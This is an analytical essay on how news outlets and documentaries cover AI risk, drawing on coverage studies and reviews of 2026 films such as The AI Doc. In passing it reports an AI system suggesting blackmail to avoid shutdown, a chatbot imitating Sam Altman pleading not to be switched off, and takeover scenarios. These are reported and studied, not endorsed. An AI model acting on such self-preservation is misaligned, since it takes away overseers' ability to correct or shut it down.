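| Societal | 50.6% | job loss, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | child abuse images, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | extinction, loss of control, AI that works against human interests |
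| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use, mining |

Many articles report several harms, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. About 1,180 articles, or slightly under 3 per cent of all the AI articles in the sample, mention existential risk. A single mention is enough for an article to count, so the share that is mainly about extinction is presumably smaller.

The other rows include forecasts as well as present harms. The study doesn't separate a story about a wrongful arrest that has already happened from one that says AI could replace millions of workers. Still, privacy and discrimination each appear in about 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. The researchers also put some catastrophic risks in other categories. They counted help with building biological weapons under content safety, and one example of a societal risk is people losing control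 of the financial system.

The researchers kept only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had found. When they checked its work on the hand-sorted summaries, it had put 14.6 per cent in a plainly wrong category. With that much error, a gap of a point or two between regions is meaningless, but the mistakes are very unlikely to have hidden a heavy focus on extinction. The sample is a more serious problem. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so they may have missed much of what the more expensive newspapers print. An average over almost three years also hides short bursts of coverage, such as in the weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023.

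Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's description of a flood of doomsday stories. They fit better with Soares's side, which expects the news to mention extinction rarely outside such bursts.

### Countries and political camps

The same team compared news coverage in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The study covers the same period and 12,385 articles that report harms. GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and this time it agreed closely with the human coders. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles but only 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones. The share of articles reporting malicious use ranged from 31.1 per cent in the United States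 to 38.6 per cent in Australia.

The MIT list includes extinction under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", a category that appeared in about a fifth of the American and Israeli articles. It also covers chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so the figure is not the share of coverage about extinction.

For the United States, the researchers also compared 69 news outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Articles about discrimination and toxic content made up 36.1 per cent of the harm coverage in right-wing outlets and 24.9 per cent in left-wing ones. But the two groups reported on different victims, so their readers could agree that AI discriminates and still have different people in mind. Right-wing outlets complained of AI that disfavours conservatives, or of Google's Gemini drawing the country's founders as people of colour. Left-wing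 outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police arresting a woman who was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software misidentified her as a carjacker.

Outlets split similarly over safety, with right-wing outlets writing about AI that could annihilate humankind or escape control and left-wing outlets writing about systems that don't work properly. The researchers give examples of this rather than counts, but in their 27-country study existential risk did appear somewhat more often in right-wing outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-wing ones (6.8 per cent). The figure for right-wing outlets in Oceania was 23.1 per cent, though the sample included very few of them. Both left-wing and right-wing outlets reported more AI risks than centrist ones.

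Europe and the Middle East gave existential risk the most attention, at 9.0 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent in North America. Africa gave it the least. These differences may not mean much, given GPT-4o's errors.

North American coverage of AI is gloomier than coverage elsewhere, but this may have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI and judge whether its tone was positive, neutral or negative. North American articles were much more likely to have a moral about caution. Piper and Pearman then did the same with 4,000 articles that their search had found but that weren't really about AI, such as articles about Air India. In North America,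 the AI articles were negative less often than these other articles (33.1 per cent compared with 40.8 per cent).

When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. That adjustment may go too far, because warning that AI is dangerous itself makes an article's tone negative. The comparison with articles on other subjects avoids this problem and is better evidence that journalists don't single AI out for alarm.

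### Coverage before ChatGPT and since

Company announcements dominate AI coverage in the older studies, as Bender's side expects. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of the articles concerned new products, announcements and initiatives, and 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company proposed to solve with it.

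After ChatGPT appeared, the timing of news coverage still depended in large part on what companies released and announced. In 2023 Columbia University's Tow Center measured how much coverage the chatbot received, but not which risks that coverage mentioned. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reports that online coverage rose sharply only in January and February 2023, about two months after the release, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and Google announced a competitor. On American television, business channels covered ChatGPT more than general news channels did, and CNBC covered it most.

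In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) found that about 10 per cent of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI from January 2025 to June 2026, compared with about 2 per cent for climate change.

The most detailed count from 2026 is *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a company that monitors the media for corporate clients. It covers 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 in 500 leading outlets across 45 national markets. Positive coverage fell from 57 per cent in 2025 to 47 per cent, and negative coverage rose from 13 to 28 per cent. The 2025 figures come from a different set of countries, so some of the change may be due to the sample. Mentions of opportunities still outnumbered mentions of risks by two to one.

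Sanchis also counted the reasons the media gave for distrusting AI. Job losses accounted for 20 per cent, misinformation for 19, cybercrime for 18, and AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight for 13. Loss of oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage but has since fallen behind cybercrime and misinformation. CARMA tracks "AI as an existential threat" as one of 16 recurring storylines, but the top four presented AI as a boost to productivity, something that needs guardrails, a trusted partner and an arms race. The count ends in June 2026, just before the companies' disclosures in July.

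Studies of particular publications have similar findings. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious about AI and wrote more about its everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found that Danish business media often focused more on opportunities and seldom wrote about companies that don't use AI. The idea of extinction can still affect the tone of coverage that is mostly about something else. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

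These counts all end before September 2026. Extinction almost certainly took up a larger share of AI news that month, but it is unclear how much larger, or whether the increase lasted.

### Who gets quoted

More than half of the prominent commentators in CARMA's 2026 sample were business executives. Chief executives made up 30 per cent, other senior executives 25, regulators 22, academics 14, non-governmental organisations and think tanks together 3, and trade unions 1. The report's summary gives the chief executives' share as "almost half", which contradicts its own chart. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries, who trusted academics the most on AI and chief executives much less.

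The imbalance was greater still at *The New York Times*. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organisations supplied 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned. Articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", but one called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", as if experts normally worked in industry. The sample covers only one newspaper over three months, but the British study of 2018 had found a milder version of the same pattern, with industry supplying a third of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government.

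These figures support Bender, who expected to find executives. They give less support to Weiss-Blatt, who expected campaigners with undisclosed funding, because campaign groups of every kind receive so little space. But an executive can also be a campaigner. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) found that Dario Amodei received only 4 per cent of the coverage given to AI company leaders in 2025, while Sam Altman received 33 per cent. Amodei's share rose to 17 per cent in the first half of 2026, after Anthropic clashed with the American government over military uses of AI. Amodei warns of catastrophe and also runs one of the companies that might cause it, but a count of job titles records him only as an executive.

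Academics with ties to industry also receive a disproportionate share of news coverage. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The 16 per cent with industry ties received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations. Ten people in each country received at least 70 per cent of that country's mentions, and more than half of the researchers were never mentioned. How often other academics cited a researcher made no detectable difference to how often the news outlets mentioned them.

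The factsheet offers two explanations for this. Large companies have press offices that bring their researchers to reporters' attention, and few universities can match them. But companies also hire the best-known academics, so fame may lead to the industry job rather than result from it. Reporters on deadline also return to people who answer quickly and speak well, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets' stories, so one appearance leads to several more.

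Better habits would not entirely solve the problem, because much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. Suppose a reporter wants to know whether an unreleased model can copy itself to another computer. An engineer at the company has seen the test results, but may own shares and need permission to talk. Someone who left a year ago can speak more freely, but knows only about last year's model. A professor with no stake in the company may understand the general problem better than either of them, but has seen only what the company chose to publish. A reporter who relies only on independent sources will therefore miss facts known mainly to people with something to gain.

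The best a reporter can do is ask each source about what they know. The engineer can describe the test, and the professor can say whether it was a good one and whether the conclusion follows. The story can also tell readers where each source works or used to work, and whether they still have money in the company. Tone also depends on who is quoted. *Disappointment or hype?* found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

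No one seems to have counted safety advocates and critics of the industry as separate groups, which would be difficult to do. Geoffrey Hinton and Timnit Gebru disagree about the extinction warnings, but most of these studies would put them in the same category because both are researchers who used to work at Google.

### When balance misleads

Reporters quote opposing sides partly because they often can't settle a technical dispute themselves. This is useful when experts are divided, because readers at least learn that the question is open, but it creates false balance when experts largely agree.

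The best-known evidence of false balance concerns climate change. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Another 35 per cent presented both views but stressed the human contribution. Even if every quotation in these articles was accurate, readers would have come away wrongly thinking that scientists were evenly split. By 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming.

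The Boykoffs could show that the coverage was biased because they had an independent statement of what scientists thought. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which reports that experts disagree about loss of control, so there is no consensus for reporters to misrepresent. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. The reviewers called the idea that AI could surpass human control "highly contested" and found many bold claims with little support. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5 per cent, but more than a third of respondents put it at 10 per cent or higher.

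The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* states that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that the whole human species is in imminent danger, but it names no survey. The statement may well be true, since a researcher can put the long-term risk at 10 per cent and still not think the danger is imminent. However, a reader could easily take it to mean that most experts dismiss the risk altogether.

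Hashim's comparison with climate reporting is weak even for the year Hashim chose. When James Hansen testified in 1988, the IPCC had not yet published anything, and its first report, in 1990, was much more cautious than its 2001 report. Giving doubters equal time was easier to defend in 1988 than in 2001, and AI risk is arguably still at a similarly early stage.

The comparison works better for questions narrower than extinction itself. A reporter creates false balance by presenting the judgement of Bengio and colleagues that alignment is unsolved and one executive's assurance that everything is under control as equally well supported. Giving equal time to a guest who says that a chatbot already on sale could exterminate humanity is also false balance, since most people who warn about extinction are talking about future systems.

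Where experts do disagree, it helps to report what they disagree about. Someone who doubts the warnings may expect AI to stay too weak to be a threat, or may expect monitoring to work. Evidence could count against either view, so readers who know which one a critic holds can judge whether new evidence weakens the critic's case. The usual format of one worried guest and one unworried guest rarely brings out these reasons. It also leaves out Bender's side, which rejects both the fears about AI and the marketing of it. Documentary makers face a similar choice when they decide which experts to interview.

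### Who pays for the coverage

Groups that warn about extinction have started to pay for some of the coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and part of 2026. A video it paid another channel to make received 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored received 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained that people now get much of their information from such creators.

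Other groups pay creators in different ways. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. The condition did not require them to express a particular opinion. A video about automation at work would satisfy it, and one of the fellows mostly makes videos about jobs.

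Hank Green, who hosted the *SciShow* episode that ControlAI sponsored, defends it by pointing to the range of views on his channels. His unsponsored interviews have included critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Green leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. His defence is reasonable, since a sponsor that wanted only believers would have chosen someone else, but it is weaker for viewers who see only the sponsored episode and miss the other interviews.

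Even without a sponsor's money, creators have a reason to be alarming, because alarm can attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a detail deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

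The AI companies also give money to journalism, and in larger amounts. Pew Research Center reported that OpenAI committed $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news organisations. That is about four years of the Future of Life Institute's planned spending on creators. Licensing deals, in which a publisher lets an AI company use its articles, can be worth far more. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed one with OpenAI in 2024 that the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. Other publishers have the opposite interest. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, so it stands to gain if a court rules against the company.

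The usual safeguard is disclosure. The Inquirer's story, for example, includes a bracketed note that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to be just as open about the donors behind AI safety groups, and there seems to be little reason to disclose one and not the other.

Organisations that fund reporting usually promise editorial independence. Tarbell, where Hashim directs grants, has received money from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which also funds a great deal of AI safety work. Tarbell says donors have no say in what its journalists publish. Even if it keeps that promise, donors still influence which subjects get a reporter, and when newsrooms are cutting specialist staff, one more reporter can noticeably change how much coverage a subject gets.

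## How documentaries present the danger

A feature documentary can spend an hour and a half on a subject that a news story covers in a few paragraphs. That is long enough to explain how AI might escape human control, why some experts doubt it will, and how likely each side thinks it is. But the best-known films of 2026 spend most of their time on the people who built AI, the people who are afraid of it, and what it is like to live with that fear.

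The most prominent documentary is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, and Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at Sundance in January 2026, opened in American cinemas on 27 March and later came to Amazon Prime Video. Roher uses "apocaloptimist" to mean someone who takes both the terrible and the hopeful predictions seriously and thinks people can still influence which come true.

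### The order of speakers in *The AI Doc*

Roher tells the story as a man about to become a father. According to Denerstein Unleashed's *Does AI spell promise or peril?* (2026), work on the film had already begun when he learned that he and his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, were expecting a child, and the news made the project more urgent. When his parents ask what he is working on, he tells them it is a movie about the end of the world.

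The filmmaker asks his interviewees questions that any viewer might ask. He begins with what AI is, as DiCristino (2026) notes in *THE AI DOC*, and he also asks whether they would have a child now. Eliezer Yudkowsky says he won't. Dario Amodei says people should do what they would have done anyway, and the optimists say there has never been a better time to be born. The blogger thezvi, in *Movie Review*, takes the extinction risk very seriously but sides with the optimists here, arguing that children are better off with whatever time they get than with none. The question makes the danger personal, but it is a poor measure of how large anyone thinks the danger is, because two people with the same p(doom) can answer it differently if they disagree about ethics.

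The pessimists speak first. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, explains that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI might seek power whatever it ultimately wanted. He says such a system needn't hate people and might treat them as road builders treat an anthill. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, says that making things smarter than ourselves is unsafe and that this is reason enough to worry. As far as thezvi can remember, the word "alignment" never comes up. Viewers therefore hear why a powerful system with the wrong goal would be dangerous, but much less about how a developer could train one by accident, or whether anyone would notice in time.

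The film changes direction when Lindy worries that her husband has become too gloomy. Roher openly looks for a reason to be hopeful, and thezvi calls this part a quest to stop panicking "regardless of the underlying truth". Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the start-up Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos, readily offer him one. They argue that technology has made life much better, that people always fear new technology, and that AI will continue the pattern. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, also appears in this part and talks almost entirely about AI's benefits, though her brother runs the same company and warns of catastrophe.

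Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and other critics of present harms come third. They raise deepfakes, inequality, lost jobs and the water that data centres use. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* complains that Gebru appears only briefly and that the film never fully explains her perspective. The order makes this worse, because by the time these critics speak, two groups have already agreed that AI will be immensely powerful and disagreed only about whether that is good. Bender disputes that premise, but coming third makes her objections look like additional worries.

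The chief executives appear last, after a discussion of the race between their companies. Sam Altman and Roher congratulate each other on starting families. When Roher asks how to make AI safe, Altman says that OpenAI releases its systems step by step, tests them, and can use its lead over competitors to be careful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says that coordination would have to be international. Amodei asks for help from governments. He also tells Roher that anyone who steps in front of this train will "get squished", according to *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026). Six months after the film opened, Amodei was publicly asking for AI development to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg declined to take part, and Elon Musk agreed but never turned up.

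After a false ending with hopeful pictures of babies, the film closes with a call for viewers to contact their representatives and press for an international treaty, and a QR code takes them to a website. The call is vague, since a treaty could require anything from shared safety tests to a complete halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published answers to questions about the film and wants a treaty that stops companies from building superhuman AI. Tristan Harris recommends a "narrow path" between full speed and a full stop. Both could support the film's call for a treaty and still disagree about what it should require.

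### Fairness and easy questions

Rotten Tomatoes counted 86 per cent of 57 reviews of the film as positive. Weiss-Blatt didn't like it at all, and objected to much more than the pairing of Fei-Fei Li with Yudkowsky. Weiss-Blatt argues that the film "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it" by putting the most frightening speakers first and telling viewers too little about them. For example, nobody mentions that Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, or that Leahy has proposed a 20-year pause in AI development.

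The strongest part of this criticism concerns Harris. The film presents him as the reasonable person between the doomsayers and the enthusiasts, and he delivers the closing call to action. Yet his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who work on existential risk. The producers have also said that Harris approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that they chose the subject after watching his presentation *The AI Dilemma*. This doesn't make Harris wrong, but viewers who take him for a neutral guide would surely want to know that he campaigns on the issue and helped inspire the film.

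The charge of false balance is weaker, because experts are divided about extinction and giving time to both sides doesn't misrepresent expert opinion. Weiss-Blatt introduces Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, which is true but leaves out his decades of work on AI risk. The worried interviewees also include Yoshua Bengio, whose technical standing is as high as anyone's.

The film lacks a good range of arguments. Experts who doubt the danger usually argue that AI will stay too weak or that monitoring will work, but Diamandis and Verdon make neither argument. They argue from the history of technology, which is weak evidence about machines that might have goals of their own. According to thezvi, the economist Robin Hanson remarked that better arguments for optimism exist, though nobody in the film makes them. thezvi still thinks the film lets outsiders see that the optimists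 have no good arguments, but a film can show only that the people its makers chose didn't give any in the footage they kept.

Weiss-Blatt also disputes several factual claims, including Ladish's statement that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail on its own. Leahy says there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already cover AI. That is correct, but most of those laws govern how companies use a system rather than how they build it. Karen Hao warns that people near data centres could run out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year while the county's golf courses used 29 billion, and that Hao had to correct a water figure in *Empire of AI* that was out by a factor of 4,500. Low use in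 one county doesn't rule out a shortage elsewhere, but Roher could have questioned Hao about her claim.

Hao is not an ally of Yudkowsky's, so her example counts against the idea that the film is lenient only towards people who predict extinction. Roher seems lenient towards everyone. Screen Daily (2026) calls the film "toothless" because Roher accepts whatever each speaker tells him, and finds his relief at the optimists' promises unconvincing. Another reviewer, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, thought the first half had so little pushback that it resembled a long advertisement for AI, and Bender would probably agree.

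thezvi defends Roher by saying that Roher lacks the expertise for a tough technical interview, and that friendly questions keep people talking earnestly. On this view, it is a strength that Roher is swayed by whoever sits in front of him, because he doesn't hide it. The defence is partly convincing, because viewers can watch a sincere, intelligent person change his mind several times in a hundred minutes, which is a fair picture of being new to the subject. However, some of the most useful questions need no expertise. Roher could have asked Altman what test result would make OpenAI stop, or how cautious it would be if it lost its lead. He is able to ask tough questions, as Screen Daily notes he did with Navalny.

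Another defence is that the film serves people who know little about AI, and that they should hear the whole range of opinion before anyone tells them what to conclude. In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, Roher describes the film as a "first date" with AI. Reviewers broadly agree about the audience. Shave, in *The AI Doc Review*, thinks it will grip casual followers and that well-informed viewers will nod along. The *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* on Roger Ebert's website praises it for starting a conversation rather than drawing conclusions. That is a reasonable aim, but newcomers are also the people least able to notice a missing argument, an undeclared interest or a follow-up question that Roher didn't ask, and interviewees may present themselves favourably.

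Both Verdon and Rob Bensinger of MIRI recommended the film. Documentaries rarely please people who disagree so completely, which suggests that Roher didn't distort what either side said. The two may also have been pleased because Verdon and MIRI's co-founder appear in the film.

Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped *The AI Doc* would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* and *The Social Dilemma* had done for their subjects. *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) presented Al Gore's case on climate change. *The Social Dilemma* (2020), which featured Harris as a leading voice, attacked social media companies, and Weiss-Blatt considers it manipulative and dishonest. Unlike Gore, who had one case to make, Roher interviews people who contradict each other. But if Weiss-Blatt is right that Harris's story gradually becomes the film's own, *The AI Doc* resembles the earlier films more than its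 long list of speakers suggests.

### The inventor's story and the ideologues' story

The British broadcaster Channel 4 commissioned *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* in 2024. It premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York in June 2026 and aired in Britain on 12 November. Its director, Nick Holt, explains the choices behind it in Creamer (2026), *BTS*. Holt's team had no scientific background and decided early to leave out anything technical, because others could explain it better and the field was moving too fast. They looked for a character instead and found Geoffrey Hinton.

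Roher's film follows a frightened outsider, while Holt's follows Hinton, an inventor who regrets what came of his invention. Hinton tried for decades to build computers that learn, and one of Holt's researchers found footage from the late 1980s of people in a television studio laughing at him for it. Holt now finds the laughter chilling. The scene implies that because the people who laughed at Hinton then were wrong, people who doubt him now are probably wrong too. But being right about whether computers could learn is only modest evidence of being right about whether they will kill us, since many people who expected great things of computers in the 1980s were wrong about other things.

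The rest of the cast are mainly people who build AI. Holt interviewed Hassabis and Anthropic's Amanda Askell, and used archive footage of Musk and Altman. In *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About Review*, Weitzman (2026) found the people who created AI scarier than the technology. Holt probably intended that reaction, having described the story as one of "power, ambition and greed" and of an arms race that could be the plot of a James Bond film. Barbara Broccoli, who produced the Bond films, became an executive producer after seeing an early cut.

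Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders* says the film is designed to instil fear and succeeds, helped by a score of eerie minor tones and digital frog noises. The reviewer came away thinking that capitalism is hurrying humanity towards self-destruction and that people need to put up guardrails quickly. Asked whether humanity is finished, Hinton says that when he is slightly depressed he thinks "People are toast", and when he is cheerful he thinks people will find a way. His answer is charming and probably honest, but it doesn't tell viewers what his estimate is or what evidence would change it.

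Holt also includes a present harm. Megan Garcia's son Sewell took his own life after a long relationship with a chatbot, and Holt presents his death as a consequence of companies rushing products to market. The same rush could plausibly cause both present and long-term dangers, which fits Hao's view that long-term fears grow out of short-term ones. Better safeguards on a consumer product might have protected Sewell, but they would do little about a system that could resist its own developers.

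In *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance a day before *The AI Doc*, Valerie Veatch traces the danger of AI to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children, and to its advocates among the founders of Silicon Valley. Engadget preferred the film to *The AI Doc*, which in its view doesn't look deeply into the forces behind AI. Of these films, Veatch's is closest to Bender and Gebru's side. It also implies a different remedy, because if the trouble lies in what powerful people believe about human worth, neither testing their products for dangerous abilities nor a treaty that leaves them in charge will fix it. The weakness of this approach is that the history doesn't show whether the extinction warnings are true, since a technology with disreputable origins can still work.

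After months of unanswered interview requests, Adam Bhala Lough hired an engineer to build a chatbot that imitates Sam Altman and made it the main character of *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. When Lough considers switching it off permanently, "Sam Bot" pleads to continue, for the greater good rather than for its own sake. Liedtke describes the scene as one of the film's eeriest and takes it as a sign of the technology's tendency towards self-preservation. The chatbot could equally have been continuing a familiar story. Chatbots learn from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many examples of machines begging for their lives, and Lough had given this one a role and a dramatic situation. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to repeat the conversation many times with the details changed, which would be hard to make interesting on film.

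### What earlier films were afraid of

Documentaries from a few years earlier gave extinction less attention. Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) covers topics ranging from military drones to AI-driven fake news. Its most quoted moment is Musk's warning that a superintelligence could become an "immortal dictator". That would be an existential risk but not extinction, because people would still be alive under its rule. Musk liked the film enough to pay for a weekend of free streaming, an early case of someone who warns about AI also paying to spread the warning.

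The two best-known films of 2019 focused more on what people would do with AI. *iHuman*, by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, dealt largely with surveillance and concentrated power, although OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever talked in it about machines far more capable than people. *In the Age of AI*, from the American public television series *Frontline*, focused on competition with China, lost jobs and the use of personal data. As late as 2020, the documentary *Machine* tried to reassure viewers that robots were unlikely to hunt them down soon. In its review, *Machine* (2020), RNZ added that people worry more about becoming redundant.

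By 2026 the order of concerns had reversed, with *The AI Doc* opening on the extinction warning and turning to jobs and deepfakes later. The speakers had changed less, since Musk had already helped to found OpenAI when he appeared in Paine's film. The audience and the products had changed more. Viewers in 2018 could ask a voice assistant about the weather but had to imagine a machine that could discuss almost anything, whereas many of Roher's viewers probably used one regularly.

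### Television and YouTube

Television reports have less time and a more rigid format. On 27 September 2026, *CBS Sunday Morning* broadcast a report by David Pogue on whether AI will kill us all. CBS News' *AI risks* (2026) lists three guests who discuss the danger (Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner) and one, Andrew Ng, whom Pogue asked whether to take the declarations seriously. Ng was outnumbered, but he co-founded Google's AI programme, so viewers could hear a doubter with technical knowledge. In this respect Pogue did better than Roher, who let entrepreneurs speak for the optimists.

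Pogue's CBS News report, *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026), begins with science fiction. According to the report, losing control to computers is one of the genre's oldest plots, but that summer it had become real at an AI company in San Francisco. Two years earlier, Geoff Bennett of PBS also began with writers and films that had imagined machines taking over, then introduced a report in which Yudkowsky predicted "inevitable doom" and others called such fears hyperbole. The two open in nearly the same way, but PBS presented science fiction as the source of a theory, while CBS presented it as a plot that had come true. "Going rogue" can mean many things, though, and a viewer who starts with *The Terminator* in mind may imagine more than happened.

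Hinton often appears on television to discuss AI. In 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that AI "might take over" (CBS News, *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*). He appeared in Pogue's programme in September 2026, and twice on Channel 4 that November, in Holt's film and in an interview about "alien beings" and a coming AI "Chernobyl", which Kennedy (2026) describes in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. He is a natural choice because he is eminent, independent of the companies and good at explaining things. But someone who saw all four programmes heard one expert four times, which is weaker evidence than hearing four experts who had reached the same view separately.

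In 2026 the American interview programme Amanpour and Company invited the computer scientist Cal Newport to explain why the AI industry should stop what he calls "doom trolling". An interview like this gives a sceptic time to set out a whole argument, which a single answer at the end of a report does not. But when the cases for and against alarm appear on separate programmes, viewers may see only one of them.

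British programmes have found inventive ways to make AI tangible. In October 2026, *The Future with Hannah Fry* on BBC Two raised the question of whether AI could do to people what people did to gorillas by putting them in zoos, as The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) reports. In an earlier edition of Channel 4's *Dispatches* about jobs, a doctor, a lawyer, a musician and a photographer competed against AI, and viewers learned at the end that the presenter was AI-generated. Corrigan, in *AI: Are we spooking ourselves?*, wonders whether people are overthinking the threat, but the trick was good journalism in at least one way. Viewers who were fooled had direct evidence of what AI could do and didn't need to trust an expert, though no programme can offer that kind of evidence for extinction.

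On YouTube, the documentary makers are often campaigners, or close to it. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* comes from AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. The channel aims to tell documentary stories about AI and its risks. The film dramatises *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and others in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. Its makers later felt they had been "circling around" their main message, so they made another film, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to take viewers through one complete argument for existential risk from loss of control.

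They were open about their purpose, and in some ways they were more thorough than Roher. The host, Aric Floyd, interviewed Nate Soares for five hours. He also spoke to a member of Congress, a former adviser to President Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose views on the book vary. The makers said where they disagreed with it. They also built a web page to help viewers decide what to do next, because they had concluded that their earlier films left this unclear. A careers organisation has an interest in such a page, since some viewers may go on to work in AI safety.

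### Why faces and dread crowd out mechanisms

The film based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was made with care, but it still had trouble getting across how an AI would kill everyone. One viewer praised the film but couldn't tell why the fictional AI released a virus, why it stopped when it did, or why it later killed everyone. Another thought the film might be too technical for a general audience. Both criticisms may be fair. A story has to show one particular sequence of events, while the argument is that many different sequences would end badly. Explaining every step makes the story sound contrived, but if the film-makers skip steps, viewers don't see why they should believe it.

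Most people will understand the anthill or gorilla analogy within seconds, and both illustrate how a more capable species can ruin a less capable one without hating it. But they leave out the part of the problem that people might still control. Developers design AI systems, test them before release and decide how much access to give them, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Much of the expert disagreement is about whether developers can do these things well enough.

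Part of the argument also gets lost between the film and its audience. Common Sense Media's *The AI Doc*, a guide for parents, summarises the opening interviews as saying that a superintelligent AI would have no use for humans and that extinction would then be imminent. Ladish's explanation had another step, because having no use for someone isn't a reason to kill them. The danger comes from an AI that wants the land or materials people depend on, or that expects people to interfere. If a professional reviewer leaves out this step, casual viewers may well remember even less of the argument.

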